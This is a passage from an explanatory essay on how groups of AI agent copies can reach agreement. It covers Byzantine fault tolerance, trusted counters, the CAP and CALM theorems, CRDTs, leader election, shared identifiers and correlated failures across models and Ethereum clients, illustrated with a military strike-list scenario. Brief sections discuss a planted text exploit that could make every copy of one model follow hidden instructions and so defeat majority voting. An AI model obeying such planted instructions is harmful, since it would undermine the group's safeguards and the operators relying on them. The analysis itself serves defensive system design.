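*Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, by Veronese, Correia and colleagues, describes MinBFT, a protocol in which each machine contains a small tamperproof counter to prevent equivocation. The counter gives each protocol message a unique number and signs it, so the leader can't send "attack" as message 7 to some copies and "hold" as message 7 to others. If it sends "hold" as message 8 instead, the recipients will notice that they are missing message 7.

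This lowers the requirement from 3f + 1 members to 2f + 1. Two quorums now need only one member in common, and as *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance using Trusted Execution Environment* (2021) points out, that member may be a traitor. That traitor still can't approve two conflicting orders, because the counter can't certify both. A group of 99 copies can use quorums of 50 and tolerate 49 traitors.

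The counter achieves this only when combined with signatures that anyone can check. *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* (Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, 2012) proved that without such signatures the group still needs 3f + 1 members, because a traitor can tell everyone the same lie about what the sender said and never contradict itself. *Making Speculative BFT Resilient* (2019) shows that trusted components such as this counter can raise the number of faults a group survives only if more than two thirds of the members have one.

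The group may split if an enemy breaches the hardware. Suppose the enemy controls the leader of the 99 copies, breaches its counter and can delay messages between the other copies. The leader sends "attack" as message 7 to 49 copies and "hold" as message 7 to the other 49. Each half forms a quorum of 50 with the leader, so one half attacks and the other holds. The group was supposed to survive 49 traitors, but one traitor with a breached counter is enough to split it. A group of 100 copies with ordinary quorums of 67 would have survived the same leader.

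An enemy may not need to open the hardware. If a restart resets the counter, the leader can use a number twice. The protocol in *Scalable Byzantine Consensus via Hardware-assisted Secret Sharing* (2016) prevents this by barring a leader that restarted unexpectedly from resuming until another has replaced it. *Vivisecting the Dissection* (2023) found a related gap in the published descriptions of two protocols. If the members don't agree on which counter the leader is using, a traitorous leader can create two and show a different one to each half of the members.

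*uBFT* (2022) recommends keeping the trusted part as small and simple as possible, since all these designs assume that it can fail only by crashing. Veronese and colleagues thought a well-designed counter was vulnerable mainly where an attacker has physical access to the machine. It therefore suits copies in a guarded data centre better than copies in vehicles that an enemy might capture.

### How fast is agreement?

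*Vantage* (2026) describes a test of agreement protocols with 100 replicas (machines that each keep a copy of the same data). Half of all transactions finished within 0.45 to 0.51 seconds, compared with more than 1.1 seconds for a rival protocol, Autobahn. The protocols all reached their limit at about the same load, handling at most 263,000 to 272,000 transactions a second. The paper attributes this to the network software they share, not to their rules for reaching agreement.

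*Aspen* (2026) describes a faster protocol that relies on synchronized clocks and estimates of network delay. With replicas in six regions, the average delay rose from 51 to 86 milliseconds as the number of replicas grew to 51, and throughput fell from 129,000 to 99,000 requests a second. The tested version trades fault tolerance for speed. It needs 5f + 1 replicas to tolerate f traitors, so 51 replicas can tolerate only ten, whereas PBFT would tolerate sixteen.

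Much of the delay comes from sending messages back and forth. *Aspen* reports that PBFT takes at least five message delays from a client's request to the reply. In a laboratory test with 4, 7 and 10 machines, *QDBFT* (2026) found that one round of agreement took about three times the network delay for both PBFT and a new protocol.

Large groups can be much slower if every member takes part in every decision. *Committee Configuration Optimization for Parallel Byzantine Consensus in a Trusted Execution Environment* (2026) reports that HotStuff's throughput fell to about 80 operations a second as the group grew, and that dividing the machines into committees working in parallel raised it. The tests that produced the figures of 80 and 270,000 used different hardware, software and ways of batching requests, so the figures don't show which protocol is faster.

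AI copies could get similar speeds if ordinary software ran the protocol and the model supplied only the initial vote. If the model had to write every HotStuff message, at thirty seconds each, the three rounds of voting alone would take three minutes, because each round needs a message from the leader followed by votes from the copies.

### What it takes to stall each method

An opponent can stall any of these methods by silencing more members than the method tolerates. The table's last column gives the alternative. All figures are for a hundred copies.

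| Method | Added assumption | Faults tolerated | What an opponent must do to stall it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paxos | Delays eventually settle | 49 crashes | Keep delays ahead of the timeouts, or keep rival leaders interrupting each other |
| Failure detectors | The others eventually stop suspecting one working copy | 49 crashes | Make every working copy look dead again and again |
| Private coins (Ben-Or) | Random choices, with a decision only with probability 1 | 49 crashes or 19 traitors | See every toss and reorder messages to suit, which can cause a long delay but almost surely not an endless one |
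| Shared coin | A joint toss that nobody can predict | 33 traitors | Predict or rig the tosses |
| PBFT and HotStuff | Delays eventually settle, and nobody can forge signatures | 33 traitors | Make delays grow faster than the doubling timeouts |
| Trusted counters (MinBFT) | Delays don't grow forever, and nobody breaches a counter | 49 traitors | Keep delays growing; breaching a counter can split the group instead |

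## What must a group give up when its network splits?

Practical systems such as Paxos and HotStuff stall when too many members stop responding. A partition, a network break that leaves groups of members unable to reach each other, can cut off half the members at once without harming any of them. Under the CAP theorem, the members can't all keep answering requests during a partition and also be sure that their answers are up to date.

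Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed this as a conjecture about web services in a talk in 2000. Two years later Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved it. Their theorem concerns a shared record that members read and update over time, whereas consensus concerns a single decision. The letters stand for three properties, which have narrow meanings in the proof:

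- Consistency: the group behaves like one machine that handles requests one at a time. A read that begins after an update has finished therefore returns that update or a later one. (Computer scientists also call this linearizability.)
- Availability: every request that reaches a working member eventually gets a response.
- Partition tolerance: the other two properties hold even if the network loses any number of messages.

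### The proof with two copies

Suppose a protocol has all three properties. Copies A and B each store the group's list of targets, which includes the north tower, and the link between them fails.

1. A scout tells A that friendly troops have taken the tower. A can't reach B, but availability requires it to respond anyway, so it removes the tower from the list and confirms the change.
2. A gunner then asks B whether the tower is a target. Availability requires B to answer too.
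3. B has received exactly what it would have received if the scout had never reported anything. In that case the correct answer would be yes, so B says yes.
4. The update finished before the gunner asked, so consistency requires B to say no. The protocol therefore cannot exist.

Gilbert and Lynch made this argument for any network of two or more members. They divided the network into two groups and assumed that every message between the groups was lost.

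Clocks don't remove the problem, because however long B waits, it learns nothing about the tower if no message arrives. But they let the group confine its wrong answers to times when messages are lost. Suppose one central copy holds the master list, and every message either arrives within two seconds or is lost. B asks the central copy and waits a little over four seconds. If a reply comes, B's answer is up to date. If none comes, B knows that a message was lost and gives the latest list it has. Without clocks, B can't tell a lost message from a slow one, so a protocol that always answers will sometimes give an outdated answer even when every message eventually arrives.

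### Why "pick two of three" misleads

A group can't choose whether its links will fail, although people often summarize the theorem as "consistency, availability, partition tolerance: pick two". Any two are possible, sometimes trivially. A group that ignores every request never gives an inconsistent answer, and one that always recites its original list always responds. But designers who "pick" consistency and availability are only assuming that no partition will happen. If one does, the members must still either stop answering or risk being wrong. Kleppmann (2015), in *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, therefore calls it misleading to say that a protocol provides partition tolerance, which is an assumption about the network.

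A group has to choose between consistency and availability while its network is split, and can have both the rest of the time.

Brewer later advised designers to look for the combination of consistency and availability that best suits each application, in a passage that *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) quotes. He also came to describe all three properties as matters of degree, since a service may answer 99 percent of its requests. Kleppmann objects that in Gilbert and Lynch's proof each property either holds or doesn't. On this view, Brewer's version is a rule of thumb that nobody can prove or disprove, and the version Gilbert and Lynch proved doesn't use the terms as engineers do.

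### Nine copies cut into five and four

Suppose nine copies share a list of targets and have orders to make at most ten strikes before dawn. At 02:00 the network splits, separating them into groups of five and four.

One option is to let only a majority act. Before a copy reads or changes the list, it must get replies from at least four of the other eight. The group of five carries on as usual, while the group of four refuses all requests until the link returns. This prevents anyone from acting on an old list, but it leaves four working copies idle. The four don't need to know whether the other five have failed or are only cut off, because they lack a majority either way.

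The majority must be a majority of all nine copies. If the four could declare the others dead and shrink the group to four, both sides would act. But this requirement can also stop the whole group. That happens if one of the five crashes during the split, leaving four working copies on each side, or if the network splits into three groups of three. If the group has to allow for even one traitor, it needs six approvals instead of five, so neither side of the original split could act.

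The other option is to let both sides act and reconcile their lists later. At 02:30 the five learn that friendly troops hold the north tower, and they remove it from their list. The four still have the tower on their list, and they strike it at 02:40. Both sides send a unit to the same bridge. By 04:00, when the link returns, the five have made seven strikes and the four have made six.

Some of this is easy to reconcile. If each side has spotted new targets, the merged list can include them all, and the second unit at the bridge has only wasted its time. But no merging rule can undo the strike on the tower or the three strikes over the limit. Acting first and reconciling later works when mistakes are easy to put right. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe a similar problem in online shops, where checking stock across every system before each sale takes too much integration. A shop may therefore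 sell an item it has run out of, then send the customer an apology and a coupon.

The nine copies can make a different choice for each kind of action. Both sides could keep recording sightings during the split, while only a majority could order a strike. This follows Brewer's later advice, but someone has to work out in advance which actions are safe to take on old information.

### How long may an answer take?

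The majority rule makes the group unavailable by Gilbert and Lynch's definition, because four working copies refuse to answer. Kleppmann points out that Brewer and Armando Fox's earlier definition was weaker, requiring only that a user can always reach some copy of the data. A gunner who can contact either side would notice little difference.

The definition also has loopholes. Only working members have to respond, so a protocol could satisfy it by shutting down the four. And since a response may take any finite time, the four could wait for the link to return and then answer correctly, which gives both consistency and availability if every partition eventually ends. Kleppmann cites a method called ABD that keeps a record consistent by waiting for replies from a majority, even with no limit on message delays. This doesn't contradict the FLP theorem, because keeping a readable and writable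 record is easier than consensus. Gilbert and Lynch's proof therefore holds only if a partition may last forever, and during an endless partition the two sides can't even reconcile their lists eventually.

Kleppmann corrected the CAP theorem by assuming that the network may lose any number of messages and that every request must still finish. Any protocol that meets these conditions can give an outdated answer even when all messages arrive, because a message may reach a copy just after that copy has answered. But the copies' lists can still end up identical whenever all messages arrive.

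Kleppmann didn't find even this version very illuminating, and suggested asking instead which operations have to wait for the network. If the link is down for three hours, an operation that needs it may take three hours. Earlier research had already established what is possible:

| Guarantee | What it means | What must wait for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Linearizability | Every read is up to date | Reads and updates |
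| Sequential consistency | All copies see the updates in one order, perhaps late | Either reads or updates |
| Causal consistency | No copy sees an update before the updates it depends on | Nothing |

If the copies' records must eventually converge, causal consistency is the strongest guarantee possible without ever making anyone wait, but it would still let B tell the gunner to fire on the tower.

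### Two agents and migration 267

Software agents can cause the same trouble without any broken link. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem*, describes running two instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on one project, each in its own directory. Both needed to write a migration, a numbered script that changes a database's structure, and each numbered its script 267. The scripts had different contents but the same file name, and the second silently overwrote the first.

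Meiklejohn, who had spent years researching distributed databases, recognized a "lost update", a problem database designers have dealt with since the 1970s. The separate directories acted much like a partition. Both instances kept working, and the only rule for reconciling their work was that the later file replaced the earlier one.

The instances could have taken each new number from a shared counter, but then neither could have created a migration while it couldn't reach the counter. Names don't have to be consecutive, though. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (2014) sorts common database rules by whether machines can keep them without consulting one another. Machines have to consult one another to number things consecutively, but not to choose unique names if each machine has its own identifier. If the instances had called their files A-267 and B-267, both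 scripts would have survived. Somebody would still have had to decide which to run first and whether they were compatible.

### Data that merges without conflict

Some data types are designed to avoid lost updates. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (Preguiça, Baquero and Shapiro, 2018) defines a CRDT as a data type in which any copy can be updated without coordination with the others, and any two copies that have received the same updates are in the same state.

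The simplest example is a set that only grows, such as a list of sightings. Two copies merge their lists by taking the union, which contains everything on either list:

$$X \cup Y = Y \cup X, \qquad (X \cup Y) \cup Z = X \cup (Y \cup Z), \qquad X \cup X = X.$$

These equations mean that the order of the messages, the way the copies group them and any repeats make no difference to the result.

Removals need more care, because if one copy deletes the north tower from its list and then merges with a copy that still has it, a plain union puts the tower back. The usual solution is to keep two growing sets, one of everything anyone has added and one of everything anyone has removed. The current list is whatever is in the first set but not in the second. After a merge, the tower is in both sets, so it stays off the list.

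Counting works in a similar way. Each copy keeps a table with one tally for each of the nine copies and changes only its own tally. To merge two tables, a copy takes the larger number in each row. The sum of the rows is the total, and merging the same table again doesn't change it. The copies need separate tallies because, if they kept only a running total, they couldn't tell which strikes two totals had in common.

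An earlier paper with the same title, *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types*, shows that copies of a CRDT will converge despite any number of failures, which consensus protocols can't guarantee. But the copies are only guaranteed to match once they have received the same updates, so during the split the four still have the tower on their list.

Mergeable data is also a poor way to assign tasks. *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) describes programming agents that claim tasks in a mergeable table. An agent writes its name beside a task, waits 50 milliseconds and checks whether its name is still there. If two agents claim the same task, the table eventually keeps only one name. But half of all updates took longer than about 50 milliseconds to spread, and one in twenty took 200 or more. Two agents could therefore each check before the other's claim arrived, and both start work. In a partition, any two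 agents that claimed the same task from opposite sides would both start it.

Merging also does not ensure that the result makes sense. *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) explains that if two agents insert incompatible definitions at the same place in a program, the merge keeps both definitions and the program breaks.

### Conclusions that nobody has to withdraw

The CALM theorem identifies the tasks that need no coordination at all. CALM stands for "consistency as logical monotonicity". A program P is monotonic if more information only ever adds to its conclusions:

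$$S \subseteq T \;\Rightarrow\; P(S) \subseteq P(T).$$

Here S and T are sets of facts, and P(S) is what the program concludes from S. By the theorem, a program can run consistently on many machines without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. Hellerstein and Alvaro credit the formal proof to Ameloot and colleagues, and *Relational transducers for declarative networking* (2010) gives a version for database queries.

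Two similar-looking tasks, detecting a deadlock and deleting an unused file, show the difference. Suppose copy 1 is waiting for copy 2 to release a tool, and copy 2 is waiting for copy 1. Anyone who learns both facts can declare a deadlock, and no news from the other seven copies can change that. But a copy that wants to delete a file it believes no other copy is using must first hear from all the others, because a message from any of them could prove it wrong.

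The hard part of the proof was defining coordination, since even a monotonic program may send messages to collect its data. Ameloot and colleagues considered every way of distributing the data across the machines. Under their definition, a program coordinates if it has to send messages for every distribution, even one where a single machine already holds all the data. For example, a copy that holds every record of who uses the file still has to ask the others whether they have more.

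Tasks that need no coordination continue when the network splits, because each side can reach its own conclusions and the group can combine them later. Avoiding coordination can also make tasks much faster when the network is whole. Hellerstein and Alvaro report that some leading data stores could spend 90 percent of their time waiting for coordination, and that a store designed to avoid it ran more than a hundred times faster.

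### Searching for a proof and spending a budget

A group searching for a mathematical proof gives up very little when its network splits. Suppose nine copies are searching and a computer checks every step, so that each lemma a copy proves stays proved. If the network splits them into groups of five and four, both groups can keep working and pool their lemmas later. They may duplicate work or find two different proofs, but their results won't contradict each other. Only negative conclusions cause difficulty. One group may decide to stop looking because nobody has found a proof, when the other group already has.

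A shared budget is the opposite case. "We have made six strikes, so four remain" turns out to be wrong if the other side has also made a strike. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems* lists this contrast among its rules. Machines can increase a counter without consulting one another if it must stay above a minimum, but not if it must stay below a maximum.

*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the theorem to tasks with more than one acceptable answer and identifies exactly which tasks escape the CAP trade-off. A task escapes if, whatever answers separated members might give based on what each has seen, some answer permitted by their combined information includes everything they said. A shared record doesn't meet this condition. In the proof with two copies, A confirmed that the tower was off the list and B later said that it was on, and no permitted history contains both.

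A vote can partly avoid this trade-off. If ballots can't be changed and all five copies on one side of the split vote to attack, they can announce the result, because they are a majority of the nine and the other four can't overturn it. If the five divide four to one, they have to wait, because they can't declare that there is no majority without excluding ballots that may still arrive.

Hellerstein calls a choice like closing the vote a commitment, because it permanently rules out some possibilities. Members can avoid conflicting commitments by coordinating, or by letting only one member make each choice. A designer could therefore give each target an owner, the only copy allowed to order a strike on it. Two copies could then never strike the same target, even during a split. But if the owner crashes, no other copy can strike that target.

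The same idea keeps the copies within their budget of ten strikes. Before they separate, the nine copies take one strike each and hold the tenth in reserve. Only a majority can release it. After the split, the five can make up to six strikes and the four can make up to four, so the total never exceeds ten. But the five now have to stop at six, even if the four use none of theirs, whereas in the earlier version they made seven.

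### Theorems and analogies

Some writers on AI have borrowed the theorem's name for problems it doesn't cover. In *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models*, Venugopal (2026) conjectures that when a question has no single right answer, a language model can't be strictly correct, unbiased and decisive at once. For example, a user may ask which of two students should get a scholarship without specifying whether merit or need matters more. The conjecture is about one model answering one prompt, with no network or other copies. It also follows almost directly from the definitions, since Venugopal counts any choice the prompt doesn't justify as biased.

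*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) makes a closer comparison, describing a tension in teams of agents between sharing one understanding of a fact and responding before every agent has finished reasoning. Teams do face this trade-off, but it is about speed. If all the messages arrive and every agent eventually finishes, the team can wait and then respond with a shared understanding, and the CAP theorem sets no limit on how long the response may take.

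## Does being identical help copies agree?

Identical copies can agree more easily than strangers can, because they have the same goals and interpret the rules the same way. But copies that match exactly can't pick one of themselves for a special role, and they all share the same weaknesses.

### What copies can take for granted

Members of a mixed group may have different goals or different ideas about how to decide, so the group can fail to agree before anyone votes. Copies of one model, given the same instructions, will usually agree without argument on a shared method for combining reports, which Lamport and colleagues required.

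Copies also tend to interpret a protocol the same way. Written rules leave gaps, and different readers fill them differently. Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared ledger that thousands of machines maintain by voting), has one written specification and several programs, called clients, that implement it. In May 2023, many machines sent out votes for old blocks. Offchain Labs' *Mainnet postmortems*, written by the developers of the Prysm client, explains that Prysm used a lot of computing power to check these votes in case the network had split into rival versions of the ledger. Another client, Lighthouse, dropped them. Dropping them worked better that day, but could have caused trouble if the network really had split. Two machines running the same client would have handled the votes the same way.

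These advantages don't weaken any of the theorems, because the theorems already assume them. The two generals have identical interests, and the FLP theorem assumes that every working member follows the protocol exactly. Being identical makes it easier for copies to meet such assumptions and to have a plan in place before they separate.

### Choosing one copy out of many

Sometimes copies have to agree that one of them will do something the others won't. Suppose four copies reach a gate, and exactly one must go through to open it from inside. Because they have the same memories, see the same gate and always choose the most likely token, either all four volunteer or all four step back. Machines running a protocol such as Paxos or HotStuff also have to choose one of the group whenever they need a leader.

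Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that identical deterministic members of a symmetric network can't elect a leader, however long they talk. *Leader Election*, a chapter of lecture notes, gives a short proof for copies that stand in a ring and work in synchronized rounds:

1. All the copies start in the same state.
2. In each round they all send the same messages, so they all receive the same messages.
3. They all do the same computation on what they received, so they end the round in the same state.
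4. The copies therefore match after every round. If one declares itself leader, so do all the others.

The argument doesn't depend on the ring. It works just as well if every copy can talk to every other.

Uneven timing sometimes helps. *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks*, by Boldi, Shammah and colleagues, considers a model in which only one member acts at a time. Two linked copies can then elect a leader, because the first to act can see that the other hasn't acted yet and make itself leader. Four copies in a ring still have no guarantee of electing one. If copy 1 acts and then copy 3, on the opposite side, copy 3 sees exactly what copy 1 saw and does the same thing. According to Itai and Rodeh's *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, Angluin's argument used a ring of four in this way. Opposite members always reach the same state, so if one becomes leader, the other does too.

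### A coin toss or a serial number

Random choices solve the problem. Itai and Rodeh designed an election for members that know how many of them there are. For a hundred copies it works like this:

1. Each copy becomes a candidate with probability 1/100, and every candidate announces itself.
2. If there is exactly one candidate, it becomes the leader. The chance of this in the first attempt is about 37 percent.
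3. If there are several, only those candidates take part in the next attempt. With three left, each stands again with probability 1/3.
4. If there are none, the same copies try again.

Two copies need two attempts on average. For large groups, the average levels off at about 2.44, so a million copies need hardly more attempts than a hundred copies do.

The copies must toss separate coins. If an operator has given them all the same random seed to make them act alike, their coin tosses will match. In every attempt, either all hundred copies will stand for election or none will, so the election will never end.

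A serial number is simpler still. If each copy's instructions include a line such as "You are copy 17", the copy with the lowest number can lead. Boldi and colleagues point out that members can also draw their own numbers at random. With 40-bit numbers, the chance that any two of a hundred copies draw the same one is about one in 220 million.

So symmetry is an obstacle in theory but easy to remove in practice, as long as somebody remembers to do it. An operator who splits a running instance in two may forget to give the two copies different identifiers, and both will then remember being copy 17.

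### Two copies with one name

Sharing a name does more harm when some copies may be traitors. *Byzantine agreement with homonyms* (Delporte-Gallet, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2013; a journal version of work first presented in 2011) studies groups in which several members, called homonyms, may share an identifier. The recipient of a message knows which identifier it came from but can't tell which homonym sent it.

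The group then has to count identifiers as well as members. Let ℓ be the number of different identifiers among n members, of which up to f may be traitors. The group always needs n > 3f, and it also needs enough names:

| Conditions | Names needed | For 100 copies and 10 traitors |
|---|---|---|
| Known limit on delays | ℓ > 3f | 31 |
| Partial synchrony | ℓ > (n + 3f)/2 | 66 |
| Either, if a traitor can send each copy only one message per round | ℓ > f | 11 |

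If message delays have a known limit, the copies that share a name can act as a single member. In each round, they send one another their states and all adopt one state chosen by a fixed rule, such as the lowest in some order. If one copy is a traitor, its whole group may behave like a traitor. Ten traitors can corrupt at most ten groups, so 31 names are enough by the usual 3f + 1 rule.

Under partial synchrony, copies that share a name may not hear from each other in time. Suppose two loyal copies are both called 17, and one sees a weak wall while the other sees a strong one. They send conflicting reports under the same name, which looks to everyone else like one traitor equivocating. The group therefore needs at least 3f + 1 names that each belong to a single copy, which the formula in the table guarantees.

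Four copies with four names can agree despite one traitor, but adding a fifth copy without a new name makes this impossible, even if that copy is loyal. Two copies then share a name, which leaves only three names with a single owner when the group needs four.

The last row of the table shows how much of the damage comes from traitors that send extra messages. A traitor that shares a name can send several messages under it in one round and so imitate several loyal copies. If the network limits each sender to one message per recipient per round, and the copies can count identical messages, eleven names are enough for agreement in the example. Okun had already observed that without names, a single traitor can make agreement impossible to guarantee, even when message delays have a known limit.

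An enemy who steals a copy's private key also creates a homonym, because the enemy's machine and the loyal copy then sign with the same name. Under Delporte-Gallet and colleagues' protocol for known delays, that loyal copy still reaches the same decision as the others, because in the last round each copy adopts the decision it hears from more than 2f different names.

### When copies fail together

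Under the 3f + 1 bound, a hundred copies can reach agreement despite up to 33 traitors. The chance of more than 33 traitors depends heavily on whether the copies fail for separate reasons.

Suppose each copy has a 20 percent chance of being compromised during a campaign, independently of the others. On average twenty fall. The chance that 34 or more fall is

$$\sum_{k=34}^{100}\binom{100}{k}(0.2)^k(0.8)^{100-k} \approx 0.00074,$$

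or about 1 in 1,360. That may be acceptable, even though a one-in-five risk for each copy is very high.

Now suppose there is also a 1 percent chance that the enemy finds one exploit that works on every copy, perhaps a passage of text that makes this model follow hidden instructions. This is about fourteen times as likely as 34 separate compromises, and it would compromise all hundred copies instead of 34. Nearly all of the risk now comes from this correlated fault, in which one cause produces many failures.

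Adding copies greatly reduces the risk from independent faults but not the risk from shared ones. A group of a thousand can tolerate 333 traitors, and if each copy is still compromised independently with probability 0.2, the chance of exceeding that limit is below 10⁻²². The chance of a shared exploit remains 1 percent.

(The 20 percent and 1 percent are invented. Nobody has a good estimate of either, and the comparison would change with other numbers. With a common exploit at one in a million, separate compromises would be the bigger worry.)

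Loyal copies can fail to agree when an exploit compromises more than a third of the group but not all of it, which can happen if, for example, only some copies have read the planted text. If the exploit compromises every copy, there are no loyal copies left to disagree.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers have long hoped to avoid shared faults through N-version programming, which means having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the outputs. This works best if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

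Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students knew not to discuss the work with each other. A program counted as finished once it had passed 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their answers with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

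Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23, including those six, were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed in the same test 1,255 times. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened about 126 times, as calculated from the statistic that Knight and Leveson report. In two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Some parts of the task were hard, and different people made the same mistakes on them. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong when a computer rounds. Others, checking whether three points lie on a line, handled an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. In the preliminary analysis, the shared faults all involved programs from both universities. The most experienced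 real-time programmer also made several of them.

Proponents of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. The original paper was fairly cautious. It covered one small program and concluded that separate versions may help less than the theory of independent failures predicts, though they could still help a good deal.

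A vote among all 27 programs would have given the right answer in every one of the million tests, because at least 19 were correct each time. Eight faulty members out of 27 is also within the 3f + 1 bound. Shared faults were ten times as common as they would have been if the programs had failed independently, but a large group could still outvote them. A group of three, the usual size in an aircraft, can outvote only one faulty member.

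Cost was the other obstacle, since N programs cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people have begun experimenting again. If one model writes all the versions, though, they may share its tendencies.

### A third and two thirds of Ethereum

Ethereum shows what shared faults do to a working Byzantine protocol with a great deal of money at stake. Its voting machines, called validators, make a block final once two thirds of them (weighted by the money they have deposited) have voted for it. They can choose among several clients, and how many choose the same one determines what a bug can do:

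- If the client has more than a third of the network, a bug that stops it leaves too few votes to make blocks final.
- If it has more than two thirds, a bug that makes it accept an invalid block can make that block final.

On 4 December 2025, nearly all the machines running Prysm ran short of computing resources. They had received votes that referred to an earlier state of the ledger, and repeatedly tried to rebuild that state, sometimes more than 700 times at once. The share of validators taking part fell as low as 75 percent. Over about four and a half hours, the network missed 248 of 1,344 blocks, and validators lost about 382 ether, Ethereum's currency, in rewards. The developers had deployed the faulty code on test networks a month earlier, but nothing there had triggered the bug.

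The remaining 75 percent was still more than the two thirds needed to make blocks final, and Offchain Labs credits the variety of clients with sparing users any noticeable trouble. But it also warns that Lighthouse may have had more than 56 percent of the network eight days later. At that share, a bug that stopped Lighthouse would also have stopped blocks from becoming final. Another eleven points would have put Lighthouse over two thirds.

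The variety of clients had protected Ethereum less well in May 2023. A flood of old votes overloaded clients including Prysm and Teku, and participation fell as low as 31 percent. The network stopped making blocks final on two successive days, though it recovered both times without intervention. Prysm had only about a third of the network then, but separate teams had written clients with a similar weakness, much as Knight and Leveson's students had written programs with similar faults. Lighthouse, which had filled the gap in the rules differently, kept running and helped the network recover.

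### Language models that make the same mistakes

Models from different companies fail independently less often than a designer might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a set of 349 models, with more options per question, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

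Errors matched even more often in a test on Colombian law. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent, although 98.4 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

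Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned such overlaps into a number of independent votes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

independent ones. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli counted a judgment as wrong if it differed from the majority of a hundred human annotators. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. However many similar models one added, the total would never pass 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have been expected to share less than one such item. With φ = 1 the formula gives one vote for any k, which is the position of a hundred identical copies that read the same report with the same settings.

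Averages like these can understate the risk to a group, which depends most on how often all its members fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including several of the strongest available in mid-2026. All 67 failed on 5.2 percent of the problems, more than twice the 2.3 percent that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs. The figure rests on only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. Even at 3 percent, all 67 models would fail on some problems, and no way of choosing among their answers could help with those.

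None of these studies measured attacks, such as text planted to fool the models. Models' weaknesses under attack may overlap more or less than their ordinary errors do. But the studies do show that having different makers is not enough to make models' errors independent.

### What a mixed group gains and gives up

Choosing a second model from another family helps, but perhaps not much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, looked at how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept a false claim at the rate

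$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Researchers read the verdicts of fifteen models from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptances fell only slightly, from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another way of reading the verdicts, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

Using a weaker model for the sake of variety can easily add more shared errors than the variety removes. Suppose two models each accept a quarter of false claims. By the formula, cutting the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of false claims that both accept from 13.0 to 11.1 percent. Cutting each model's error rate from 25 to 20 percent, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers it to 9.8 percent. Chen found that a varied group beat repeated answers from one model when the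 models were about equally good, but that combining models rarely beat the single best one.

The case for variety is stronger with exploits, where the aim is to keep any one weakness from affecting more than a third of the group. Using four different models, with 25 copies of each, would achieve this. Suppose each model has a 1 percent chance of falling to an exploit, independently of the other three. The chance that at least one model falls rises to 3.9 percent, because there are now four targets, but the chance that two or more fall is only 0.06 percent.

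Whether mixing models helps depends on how much of the limit is already taken up by copies that fall separately. If each remaining copy has a 20 percent chance of falling separately, an exploit that takes 25 copies will usually be joined by about 15 more traitors among the other 75, for a total of 40, which is over the limit of 33. The total risk of exceeding the limit is then about 3.9 percent, compared with 1.1 percent for a hundred copies of one model. If each copy's separate risk is 5 percent instead, the mixed group's total risk is about 0.1 percent and the uniform group's is 1 percent. So mixing models can more than triple the risk or cut it to about a tenth, depending on each copy's separate risk, which the designer probably doesn't know. And if one exploit can work on all four models, no mixture of them can bring the total risk below that exploit's probability.

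A mixed group also loses the advantages of identical copies. Its members can't predict one another by consulting their own reasoning, and they may read the same instruction differently. Even correct members may give different answers. In an experiment before Knight and Leveson's, programs that did the same calculation in different orders got slightly different numbers, which made some look faulty. Knight and Leveson dealt with this by giving every programmer the same function for comparing numbers, accepting slightly less variety so that the vote would work.

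Designers can make some failures more independent without changing the copies' judgment. A hundred copies of one model could partly meet Castro and Liskov's standard for independent failures by running on different systems under different administrators and using several independently written implementations of the agreement protocol. This would limit the damage from a break-in at one data centre, but it would not protect against a text that exploits the model itself, because every copy that read it would have the same weights.

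## What happens when AI agents are asked to agree?

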